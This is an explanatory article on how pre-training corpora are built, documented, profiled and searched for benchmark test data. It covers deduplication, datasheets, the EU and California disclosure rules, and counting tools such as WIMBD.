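# Documenting and searching pre-training corpora, and checking them for benchmark test data

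## Background: training corpora, benchmarks and the kinds of overlap between them

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge from a pre-training corpus, a collection of mostly web text on which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Corpora and benchmarks both tend to come from the public internet, so some benchmark questions, often with their answers, end up in the training text. Overlap means that a corpus contains text that matches a benchmark item, whether or not this affected any score. Contamination is the narrower case in which a model was trained on the overlapping text, so its score may no longer measure how well it answers questions that were not in its training data.

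### How a web corpus is made

Many large corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation's public archive of web pages, which gains a new crawl most months. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the June release contains 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts, or 354.59 TiB of uncompressed content, collected between June 2 and June 18. Only 479 million of the addresses were new to the archive, so more than three quarters had been crawled before. The October 2026 release is slightly larger, at 2.16 billion pages and 371.19 TiB.

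Most of that bulk is page code. In compressed form, the June page archives take up 82.68 TiB and the plain text that the foundation extracts from them takes up 5.69 TiB. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model whose developers ran their own crawler, warns that many off-the-shelf extraction methods drop mathematics and code while keeping the text around them. A maths problem can then remain in a corpus without its formula, and a search for the complete problem will miss it.

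Filtering and deduplication come next, and they remove nearly everything. The fullest public account is by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can download. They began with 104 Common Crawl releases holding 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules threw out spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. The team then removed duplicates in three passes:

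- An exact pass computed a short fingerprint of each document's text and discarded documents with identical fingerprints. Two thirds of the pool went, leaving 12.8 billion.
- A fuzzy pass used MinHash, a method that estimates from small samples how much text two documents share, to find pages that differ only in, say, a header. That left 9.8 billion.
- A substring pass cut out stretches of 500 bytes or more that recurred anywhere, keeping at least one copy of each. It removed 14% of the remaining text but few whole documents, and 9.7 billion were left.

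The substring pass catches repeated junk text that comparisons of whole documents cannot. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl. Microsoft AI also removes some documents that are similar in meaning to others. It finds them with an embedding model, which turns each document into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers.

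None of this specifically removes benchmark questions. Deduplication reduces a thousand identical copies of a quiz page to one, but if the page contains benchmark questions, the remaining copy still overlaps with the benchmark.

The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how much of each source to train on. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, discarded the lowest-quality pages and repeated the best up to seven times. Their quality classifier learned from positive examples that included chat transcripts and answers to forum questions, so it probably gives high scores to pages in question-and-answer form, which is the form of most benchmark items. The finished mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages and the rest mainly from academic PDFs, code and mathematical text.

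Because of mixing, the number of copies of an item in a corpus differs from the number of times a model trains on it. In Microsoft AI's final mix, the model trained on high-quality maths text 5.28 times on average and on general web text 0.55 times. It may therefore have trained five times on an item from a maths page, and perhaps never on an item from an ordinary web page. A match in a raw crawl is even weaker evidence that a model trained on the item, because filtering may have removed the page.

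Training corpora have grown quickly. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) counted about 154 billion tokens in C4, 286 billion in the Pile and 1.02 trillion in RedPajama, three widely used open corpora from the years before. They used a general word-splitting rule rather than any model's own tokenizer, so the comparison with later figures is rough. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training on 20.7 trillion tokens, and Microsoft AI used 30 trillion for the main run alone. An open collection by Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) also reaches 30 trillion, in almost 200 languages.

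### The stages of training

In pre-training, the model learns to predict text across the whole of such a mix. In mid-training, it continues the same task on a much smaller selection (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3) that favours mathematics, code and question answering. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions using example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and rewards for good or correct answers.

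The risk of benchmark contamination differs between training stages. Ettinger and colleagues held back structured task data, such as question-answer pairs and chat examples, until after pre-training. Mid-training supplied less than 2% of the tokens used to train Olmo 3's base model, but most of the text that resembles test questions. A check that covers only the pre-training corpus can therefore find no overlap even when the model trained on benchmark items later.

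### What a benchmark score assumes

A benchmark such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) is a sample from a much larger set of similar possible questions. Its score is useful as an estimate of how the model would do on that larger set, and the estimate works only if the model answers the sampled questions in the same way as it would answer the others. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) treats a score as a claim about capability, which contamination undermines by mixing in what the model has memorised. For example, a model that can answer 60% of new questions would score about 64% on a 100-question benchmark if ten of the questions had leaked and it recalled all ten answers. Whether real models do recall leaked answers is harder to establish.

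Most benchmarks are divided into a training split that developers may use freely, often a validation split for tuning, and a test split for the final score. Overlap with the training split is normally legitimate, but it becomes a problem when evaluators also score models on that split, as some do to get a larger sample.

### The forms of overlap

The passage in an invented reading-comprehension item reads, "Harle Bridge opened in 1874 with nine stone arches. The flood of 1903 carried away two of them, and a steel span took their place." The question is "How many stone arches did Harle Bridge have after the flood of 1903?" and the answer is "Seven". Traces of this item could appear in a corpus in at least six forms.

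| Form | Text in the corpus | Result of an exact search for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question with answer | A quiz page with the question, followed by "Answer: seven" | Hit |
| Question alone | A worksheet with the question and no key | Hit |
| Source passage alone | A local-history page with the two sentences about the bridge | Miss; a search for the passage would hit |
| Reworded copy | "A river in spate destroyed two of a viaduct's nine stone arches. How many still stood?" | Miss |
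| Translation | "Wie viele Steinbögen hatte die Harle-Brücke nach dem Hochwasser von 1903?" | Miss |
| Whole dataset file | A data file with this item and thousands of others, each with passage, question and answer in labelled fields | Hit, along with the rest of the benchmark |

Exact searches most often find the most worrying form of overlap, a benchmark question together with its correct answer. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched several corpora for the questions of 24 benchmarks and used a language model to sort the items with heavy overlap. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus, 82.6% of those items had the question and the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% had the question without the answer. In an unfiltered Common Crawl release from January 2025, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. In a few per cent of items, the answer appeared in ordinary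 prose after the question. These shares cover only what an exact search can find, so they don't measure how common reworded copies and translations are.

A passage on its own gives away much less than a passage with its question and answer, because the model still has to work out the answer, for example by subtracting one number in the passage from another. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) distinguish text contamination, where the corpus contains only an item's input text, from ground-truth contamination, where the prompt and the answer follow that text. Ground-truth contamination generally raised scores more in the small models they trained from scratch. This distinction is easy to miss in published figures. For reading-comprehension benchmarks such as SQuAD and CoQA, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages but not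 the questions, so a high rate shows that the source text is on the web but not whether the questions are.

Reworded copies, or semantic duplicates, need not come from the benchmark. Microsoft AI points out that well-known programming exercises recur across homework sets, exams, interviews and competitions, and that people who solve them independently write much the same code. Similarly, a teacher who had never heard of Harle Bridge could have written the viaduct question above, which shares no run of more than three words with the original item but poses the same task. Teams disagree about whether training on such a question counts as cheating or as ordinary study.

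Translations of test items matter less for a corpus like Olmo 3's, whose language filter keeps only English web pages, than for a multilingual corpus. Some translations are also separate benchmarks. MGSM, for example, consists of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, so a leak of either set also leaks the other to some degree.

A dataset file contains all of a benchmark's items together, in a uniform layout and usually in the published order. Some tests that need no access to the training data look for signs that a model has learned that order. Braun notes that these tests cannot detect items that entered the training data one at a time or were reworded.

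### How benchmark items get into a corpus

Benchmark items were often on the web before the benchmark existed. Xu and colleagues traced individual hits to their pages and found that AIME-2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench, a set of software faults from public code repositories, overlap with the web because their makers took the items from there. The corpus and the benchmark drew on the same source, so the overlap arises without a leak, and keeping the benchmark's own files out of the corpus does not prevent it.

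In other cases, later documents copy text from the benchmark. Quiz sites and newer benchmarks reuse its questions, which is how Xu and colleagues explain a hit for GSM8K. Papers and blog posts also quote items as examples. Another of Xu and colleagues' hits was an OpenbookQA question about what a red-tailed hawk is likely to swoop down on, which entered the Pile with its answer through a research paper on arXiv. Developers value academic papers and often repeat them in training data, so quotations in papers may matter more than the number of pages suggests.

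Benchmark files usually enter training corpora through hosting sites and code repositories. Microsoft AI excludes from its web data huggingface.co, where many benchmarks can be downloaded, and similar sites. Such a rule filters by web address, so it cannot exclude a copy in a student's personal repository or on a mirror with a different name. Public GitHub code is a large part of many training mixes.

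The newest route to overlap is data that developers produce or reshape for training. Flan, a popular collection of instruction examples, consists of benchmark data put into templates. When Ettinger and colleagues checked their mid-training sources, they found much of the overlap in existing datasets such as Flan and Nemotron, and in many cases it was a complete validation or test split. Synthetic data can closely resemble a benchmark even when nothing is copied. For one source, the same team generated 100 problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. For another, they had a model write questions about Wikipedia passages, following constraints modelled on the instructions given to the annotators of reading-comprehension benchmarks. If a benchmark uses the same passage, the model could well write a near copy of the benchmark's question. Microsoft AI avoids the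 problem in pre-training by using no text that language models generated.

### Two directions for a check

Researchers can compare a benchmark of a few thousand items with a corpus of trillions of tokens by indexing either the benchmark or the corpus. An index is a data structure that allows a search without reading the whole text.

One way to check a corpus for benchmark test data is to index the corpus and look up each test item. An investigator can search for "How many stone arches did Harle Bridge have", get a count within seconds, and open the documents that contain it. Xu and colleagues work on this approach. Indexing a large corpus takes weeks of machine time, but investigators only have to do it once and can use the same index to check benchmarks released later.

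The other way is to index the benchmarks and scan the corpus for matches. The program stores short runs of consecutive tokens, called n-grams, from every benchmark item, then reads the training documents and checks whether they contain any of the stored n-grams. Ettinger and colleagues' tool, decon, works this way. It samples each document at regular intervals, and where a sample matches, it examines the neighbouring text to see how far the match extends. The benchmark index is tiny compared with a corpus index, and the program can drop a matching document as soon as it finds one, which suits a developer who is cleaning data before a training run. However, every new benchmark requires another pass over the corpus.

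Only the second way requires the full corpus during the check. An outsider can use a laptop to test one benchmark against a corpus that someone else has already indexed. A developer with a new data mix and a fixed list of benchmarks has little reason to build a corpus index first.

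## Reading the written documentation of a corpus

A check for benchmark overlap usually begins with the corpus's documentation. Reading it takes an afternoon at most, requires no access to the data and sometimes answers the question, for instance when the makers list a benchmark among their sources. More often the reader has to infer whether there is overlap, because none of the standard forms for describing a dataset contains a question about other people's test data.

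### Forms for describing a dataset

The best-known form of documentation is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet has about fifty questions in seven groups, covering the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They want people to fill it in by hand because it is partly meant to make dataset creators think about what they are doing.

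A few of the questions are indirectly relevant to overlap. Creators give the period over which they collected the data, any redundancies they know of, how they preprocessed it and whether their cleaning software is available. Another question covers training and test splits, but only the dataset's own.

The data statement, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, records who wrote or spoke a text, in which variety of language, and who labelled it. Gebru and colleagues cite Bender and Friedman's point that the labellers' native language and socioeconomic status may be worth recording. The language field is the useful one for judging overlap with test data, since a corpus of English text is unlikely to contain many translated test items.

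Dataset cards are shorter. Gebru and colleagues describe Google's version as a lightweight datasheet. In the template from *Data Cards* (2022), creators choose a purpose such as research or production, list the fields of application, and summarise the suitable uses and any unsuitable ones they know of. The field for unsuitable uses would be a natural place to warn that a corpus contains a certain benchmark, so that nobody trains a model on the corpus and then tests it on that benchmark, but creators have to think of adding this warning themselves.

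All these forms suit small labelled datasets better than web crawls. Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions on a set of face photographs and a set of film reviews sorted by sentiment. Each set has one kind of item, a label for every item, and few enough items for one patient person to look through. A crawl has no labels or labellers, so much of the form stays blank. Its makers also can't ask millions of web authors about their backgrounds or consent. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge this limit for scraped data, and they expect the form to need changes for data that change often.

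A worse problem for anyone checking a corpus for benchmark test data is that a datasheet records only what the corpus's makers know, and nobody has read an entire web corpus. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets as proof of a dataset's contents, even for small datasets.

### The datasheet for the Pile

*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) fills in the form for a corpus released a year earlier by EleutherAI, then an unfunded research group. The Pile holds 211 million documents (825 GiB) from 22 sources, and many answers have a short entry for each source. The team admitted that they had no idea how representative any of the sources was, and they considered it impractical to check that every text was what it was supposed to be.

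The datasheet's list of sources is the most useful part for checking overlap with benchmarks. It includes arXiv papers, GitHub code, Wikipedia, a filtered sample of Common Crawl, and Stack Exchange questions with up to three well-rated answers each. All of these can contain benchmark items. Another source, DM Mathematics, is a dataset of algebra, arithmetic and calculus problems that DeepMind generated to test whether neural networks can learn to solve them. According to the datasheet, the Pile contains the entire dataset, so a reader would conclude that any model trained on the Pile has been trained on the dataset's test problems.

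That conclusion may be wrong, because the datasheet uses the word "entire" loosely. It also lists the whole of PG-19, a collection of old books that DeepMind divided into 28,602 for training and 150 for validation and testing. But the Pile's document count for PG-19 is 28,602, which matches the training split alone. The Pile may also contain just the training split of the maths problems, and only a search of the text would settle this.

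Collection dates are the next thing to look for. Biderman and colleagues report that they collected everything between 1 June and 1 September 2020. Their corpus therefore can't contain the files of a benchmark published later, such as GSM8K, which appeared in 2021, though it may contain questions that a later benchmark took from older web pages.

The Hacker News posts run to about 20 September, nearly three weeks past the stated end date, and two entries still contain the placeholder "[date]". A few weeks make no difference for most benchmarks, but they could for MMLU, which came out that month.

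The datasheet's answers about processing help show which benchmark data could have entered the corpus. The team kept only small GitHub repositories and files under 100 KB, then took a sample of what was left. A data file with thousands of benchmark items is usually larger than 100 KB, so the filter probably kept out many complete copies. It would still have let through a benchmark split into small files, or a page of documentation with a few sample questions. The team also repeated some sources on purpose and removed duplicates from only two of the web-based ones, so the datasheet gives little idea of how many copies of an item a model would have been trained on.

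The datasheet contains nothing about decontamination, and its form has no question on the topic. Readers learn from it that the Pile includes arXiv papers up to July 2020, but not that one of those million or more papers quotes the OpenbookQA question about the red-tailed hawk.

### A recent open corpus

Ettinger and colleagues document Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3, in a long technical report that includes their filtering counts, source shares and decontamination findings. A reader of the Pile's datasheet has to guess these from file sizes and dates.

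A report like this follows no common format, so a reader comparing two corpora has to search two long documents for the same facts. The reader also has to note which training stage each statement covers, because a statement about decontamination in one stage does not apply to the others.

Both teams published their data, so a reader who doubts the documentation can check it against the corpus. Most commercial models are trained on corpora that are not public, so outsiders have only the written disclosures. Two laws now set minimum requirements for these disclosures.

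### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The form to fill in comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which describes it as a "common minimal baseline". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, set out its structure. It is six pages long and has three parts:

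- General information covers the provider, the model, and the types and overall size of the training data.
- The list of data sources has separate subsections for public datasets, non-public datasets, crawled and scraped web content, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
- The part on data processing covers how the provider respects limits on text and data mining, and how it removes illegal content.

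Three of the fields help a reader check for overlap with benchmarks. Providers name the main public datasets they used, give the month they last collected data, and list the web domains they scraped the most text from (the top 10% by volume, with a shorter list for small companies). A reader can search the lists of datasets and domains for a known benchmark collection or a large quiz site.

The summary has no field for decontamination or evaluation data. Legislators wanted it mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and asked for broad coverage rather than technical detail.

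The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Few providers had complied before enforcement began. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller organisations, and a file in the repository of Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template but was not presented as following it. Finding them took some effort because the law doesn't require them to be published in a particular place. The likely places are the model's repository, the provider's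 legal or compliance page, and the technical report.

The team scored the five documents on 242 points and converted the results into grades. The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The Phi-4 document got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. In it, Microsoft answered a question about whether the developers trained on public data by saying that it complies with the laws on personal information.

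The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how much a reader can learn about overlap. Bria AI's summary earned a B+ and an A partly because the company reports training only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, is more useful for checking overlap. Its section on public datasets scored 96% for transparency, so a reader can compare the dataset names with a list of benchmark-derived collections. However, the summary omits the earlier model from which Hugging Face developed SmolLM3-3B.

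The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, has a similar gap. Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and Mistral had published no summary. Bielik's own data may contain no benchmark items, but any that Mistral's model had already learned would not appear in the documentation.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 came into force on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since January 2022, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics:

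- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points
- any copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- any personal information or aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, with its purpose
- the period of collection (and whether it continues), and the dates of first use in development
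- any use of synthetic data

A developer that removed test questions could report the removal under cleaning, while the EU template has no equivalent place for it. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer can describe its filtering in a general sentence without naming any benchmarks.

xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, challenged the law in court three days before it took effect. The company argues, among other things, that information about its data is a trade secret. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Jones Walker, another law firm, points out that this ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

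The case then went to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a background page from the AI policy organisation CAIDP, the deadline for outside briefs is 22 July and a decision is expected later in 2026. The page also lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working to comply.

### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest comparison of companies. It scores 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using reports from seven companies and the team's own searches for the other six. The average was about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. Part of that drop may come from changes to the scoring, because the team made several criteria stricter and 55 of the indicators were new.

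Training data was among the weakest areas. Companies averaged 15% on the five indicators for data properties (size, languages, subject areas, outside access and replicability), and eight of the thirteen scored zero. They averaged 31% on how they acquired the data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but note that this can't explain the wide gaps between companies.

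One of the new indicators is whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training data and the datasets it uses to evaluate capabilities. No company earned this point, although 12 of the 13 published capability scores. IBM earned every available point for its training data but still missed this one, so a company can be very open about its sources without reporting the overlap. Companies may have run checks, but none published one that met the index's standard for the flagship model it had in May 2025.

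### A checklist for the reader

A reader usually can't tell from written documentation whether a given item is in a corpus. The exception is when the makers name a complete benchmark among their sources, though the reader still needs to check which splits they mean. Other kinds of statement each support only a limited conclusion.

| Look for | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
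| Named sources and datasets | Whether a benchmark, or a collection built from benchmarks such as Flan, went in as a source | Items that other sources quote |
| Collection dates for each source | That the files of a benchmark published later are absent | Whether its questions were already on the web |
| Filters on language, file size or website | Which routes into the corpus are narrower | Copies that passed the filters |
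| A decontamination statement | Which benchmarks and splits the makers looked for, and by what rule | Reworded copies, and any benchmark not on the list |
| Mixing proportions | Roughly how often a model trained on a source | How often it trained on a particular item |
| Training stages covered | Which stages the other statements apply to | Everything in the remaining stages, and in any earlier model that the developers started from |

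A blank field means the answer is unknown. Blankvoort and colleagues advise providers to mark fields that don't apply, because otherwise a reader can't tell a source the provider never used from one it used but didn't document.

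## Profiling a corpus by counting

Anyone with a copy of a corpus can fill in much of what its documentation leaves out by running a program over every document once, without an index or a list of benchmarks. The program counts web addresses, repeated phrases, identical files and documents of each length. The totals show where the text came from and which parts look unusual.

### The audit of C4

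*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first audits of a web-scale corpus. It examined C4, which Google researchers had made from the April 2019 Common Crawl release to train the model T5. The Google researchers had released only the scripts for recreating C4, which cost thousands of dollars to run, so Dodge and colleagues published the text at three levels of filtering.

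| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages with no other filter | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the list of banned words | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Full C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

Some of the filters would damage benchmark items without removing them. The scripts delete every line that has fewer than three words or lacks closing punctuation. On a quiz page, they would keep the line "How many stone arches did Harle Bridge have after the flood of 1903?" but delete "Answer: seven". C4 therefore probably contains many questions without their answers.

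When Dodge and colleagues counted tokens by website, the largest source was patents.google.com, ahead of Wikipedia and the New York Times. It supplied about 91,000 patents, or one document in 4,000, and ranks first only because patents are long and the rest of the corpus comes from millions of sites. Open-access science publishers are also among the top 25 sources, and US military sites contributed nearly 34 million tokens.

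The patents also contain machine-generated text. Google automatically translates foreign patents into English, and just over 10% of the patents in C4 come from patent offices that require a language other than English. The machine-translated share is at most that high, since applicants may file their own translations. Many older patents were scanned, and character-recognition software turned the scans into text with misspelt and missing words. An exact search for a passage will miss copies with such errors.

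### What the word filter removed

C4 also excludes every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The table shows that this filter removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for the pages that stayed, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

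Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist includes the word "sex", so it would remove a page of medical exam questions that gives a patient's sex from C4. It was especially likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation. Of 50 removed pages that the team read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

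The filter also removed pages in some dialects more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier trained on 60 million tweets, with US census data on race and ethnicity, to assign each page to a variety of English. The filter removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English.

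A later paper, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), casts doubt on the labels but supports the general finding. Three native speakers of African American English read C4 texts that the same classifier had assigned to their dialect. They recognised features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the texts, depending on the classifier's confidence, and the share was lowest among the texts labelled with the highest confidence. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% therefore describes a group of pages that were perhaps mostly not in the dialect. However, Deas and colleagues also looked for 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as "he be driving", and found that the word filter had made all of them rarer.

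The same word list has a similar side effect on more recent web pages. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied the list to samples from an August 2024 crawl. Among sentences that name a person, it removed 4.2% of those about Western women and 2.3% of those about Western men.

### Counts that fit in memory and counts that don't

Elazar and colleagues turned this kind of audit into a reusable toolkit, WIMBD, named after the title of their paper. It has a search function and a counting function. The counting function uses map-reduce, a standard way to divide up a large job. Each processor independently counts what is in its share of the files (the map step), and the program then adds the partial counts together (the reduce step). On a rented machine with 224 processors, measuring the length of every document in C4 took nine minutes and cost about $1.40.

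If all the possible values fit in memory, the program keeps a separate counter for each one and the counts are exact. This works for web domains, of which C4 has 15.7 million. It doesn't work for 10-grams, because most sentences contain new ones and the list soon becomes too long to fit in memory. It also doesn't work for finding duplicate documents, because the program would have to hold the full text of every document, which would take more than 800 GB for C4.

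In these cases WIMBD uses a hash function, which converts a string into a number that looks random but is always the same for that string. The program sets up a table with a fixed number of counters. For each 10-gram in the corpus, it uses the hash to pick a counter and adds one. It keeps the text of only the most common 10-grams so far, such as the top 10,000, and drops the lowest when another overtakes it.

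The drawback of this saving is that two different strings can share a counter, which is called a collision. Suppose that "How many stone arches did Harle Bridge have after the" occurs three times in C4 and shares a counter with a row of ten question marks, which occurs about 9 million times. The program would give a count of about 9 million for both. Collisions can only raise a count, so a high count may be wrong, but a count of zero proves that the exact string is absent.

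When the program estimates how many different strings a corpus contains, collisions instead make the result too low. The program marks one slot in a table for each string and counts the marked slots, so strings that share a slot count only once. For The Stack, a corpus of source code, this gave 4,294,966,820 different words and symbols. That is 476 short of 2^32, a natural size for such a table, so nearly every slot was almost certainly marked and the true number is higher. If the hash function spreads *n* strings evenly over *m* slots, a fraction of about e^(−n/m) stays empty. With 476 empty slots, *n* would be about 16 times *m*, or nearly 70 billion.

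A larger table makes collisions rarer, and for some counts collisions don't matter in practice. Elazar and colleagues repeated their duplicate count with a different random seed, and none of more than 7 billion hashes had a different count. All the analyses of C4 together took about 47 hours and cost $443. The 10-gram analysis took nearly nine of those hours.

### What the counts showed in ten corpora

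Elazar and colleagues ran WIMBD on ten corpora, including C4, the Pile, RedPajama and OSCAR, another corpus built from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a duplicate if another document in the corpus had exactly the same text. By this measure, about half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates. This count includes the copy of each text that a developer would keep, so removing the extra copies would shrink RedPajama by only about a quarter.

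| Corpus | Documents with an identical copy | Documents that are surplus copies |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 66% | 35% |
| RedPajama | 49% | 26% |
| OSCAR | 38% | 34% |
| C4 | 0% | 0% |

The Pile's makers repeated some sources on purpose, which explains its high share of duplicates. In OSCAR, a smaller number of texts recur far more often. The most common, a notice telling visitors to register before they log in, appears 1.8 million times. RedPajama's most common document is a nearly empty entry from a database of plant names, with 214,000 copies.

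The most common 10-grams are mostly junk too. Rows of question marks, full stops and dashes are the most common in C4, and a row of dashes is the most common in the Pile. Others come from blog comment forms, leftover page code and the numbering of academic references. These common 10-grams matter for a benchmark check because a test question may contain a row of dots or dashes where the answer goes. A program that treats any shared 10-gram as a match would then flag millions of unrelated pages.

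Document lengths normally form a smooth curve, and a spike at one exact length usually comes from a template or a cut-off. OpenWebText, for example, has a spike at 100,000 characters because its makers split longer documents at that point. C4 has spikes from a phone-number lookup site whose pages differ only in the number, so a search for exact duplicates misses these pages.

Nearly 1% of the Pile's documents are exactly 8,194 characters long. Elazar and colleagues traced them to the DeepMind dataset of maths problems, which had been cut into documents of that length. The datasheet by Biderman and colleagues supports this. It lists 1,014,997 documents from that dataset, totalling 7.75 GiB, or about 8,200 bytes each. Nearly 1% of the Pile would be about 2 million documents, twice as many as the datasheet lists, so the dataset was probably one of the sources that the Pile's makers repeated.

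The team also searched for personal data, using patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They read up to 100 matches of each kind in each corpus to check how many were genuine. The phone-number pattern matched 505 million strings in The Stack and 75 million in RedPajama, but only 9% of the matches they read in The Stack were phone numbers, compared with 94% in RedPajama. RedPajama therefore has more real phone numbers, an estimated 70 million against 45 million in The Stack. In source code, the email pattern also matched names of software packages followed by an @ sign and a version number.

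Reading a sample of matches in this way measures precision, the share of matches that are genuine, but doesn't estimate how many genuine cases the pattern missed. Anyone who counts lines beginning with "Answer:" to estimate how much quiz material a corpus contains should do the same check, which also won't show how much quiz material the count missed.

### Signs of overlap in a profile

Several of these counts help an investigator decide where to search for benchmark data, although none of them involves a benchmark. Counts of web domains help most directly. In *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) found that the DCLM web corpus included an educational website with a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, along with answers and explanations.

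A list of the largest domains would probably not include such a site. Half of the domains in C4 contribute fewer than 1,000 tokens each, and a domain with 140,000 tokens is in the top 1%. It is better to search the full list for known quiz, exam-preparation, homework and code-hosting sites. The largest domains can still show whole categories of risk. For instance, Elazar and colleagues attribute more than 12% of RedPajama to arxiv.org, and research papers often quote benchmark items. But only five of their ten corpora came with usable web addresses, and the Pile was not one of them.

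Clusters of documents with the same layout are another sign of benchmark data, because a benchmark's items usually share a template. A spike in the length curve or a frequent 10-gram such as "Choose the correct answer from the following options" (with its punctuation) can lead to a set of exercises that no documentation mentions. Both reading some of the documents and searching for the benchmark itself are then necessary. For example, the maths problems in the Pile look like test questions, but Elazar and colleagues searched the Pile for three algebra test sets from the same maths dataset and found none of the items. This fits the suspicion that the Pile includes only the training split, although a difference in formatting could also have hidden the test items.

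A finding about one corpus can also apply to others that contain the same documents. About 592,000 documents appear in all three of the Pile, RedPajama and The Stack, which each include code from GitHub. Half of RedPajama's distinct documents are also in C4. If an investigator finds a benchmark file in one of these corpora, it makes sense to check the others for it. An absence of shared documents is less informative, because a small change in formatting gives a text a different hash. Documents from C4 make up only 0.04% of mC4-en, the English part of a later and larger version of C4, though both started from Common Crawl. Elazar and colleagues suspect that formatting explains the low overlap.

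### Quality filters and benchmark items

Quality filters can remove far more text than word lists do. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, a filter that kept pages resembling a reference collection of web text removed between 33% and 45% of the sentences that name a person. If such a filter prefers pages that look like exam questions, filtering will increase the share of benchmark items in the corpus.

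Godey and colleagues tested this with 15 benchmark items from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K and 10 from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They wrote each item out as a separate document with its question, any answer options and the solution. They then mixed these 35 documents with 99,965 web pages and had four quality classifiers rank all 100,000. The DCLM project's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, also ranked these items consistently high, but the team's own classifier did not.

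The classifiers' training explains much of the difference. DCLM's classifier, like the one used for Olmo 3, learned to give higher scores to text in question-and-answer form. Its examples of good text were synthetic instructions with responses, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from ratings of how useful a page would be for teaching schoolchildren. Godey and colleagues trained theirs on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, which don't particularly favour exam questions.

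Other studies confirm that these classifiers respond to form as well as quality. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) rewrote documents in the style of Wikipedia, which reversed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of them. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained like DCLM's gave many well-written, informative pages almost no chance of being high quality. That classifier had been trained with ordinary web pages, both good and bad, as its examples of low quality.

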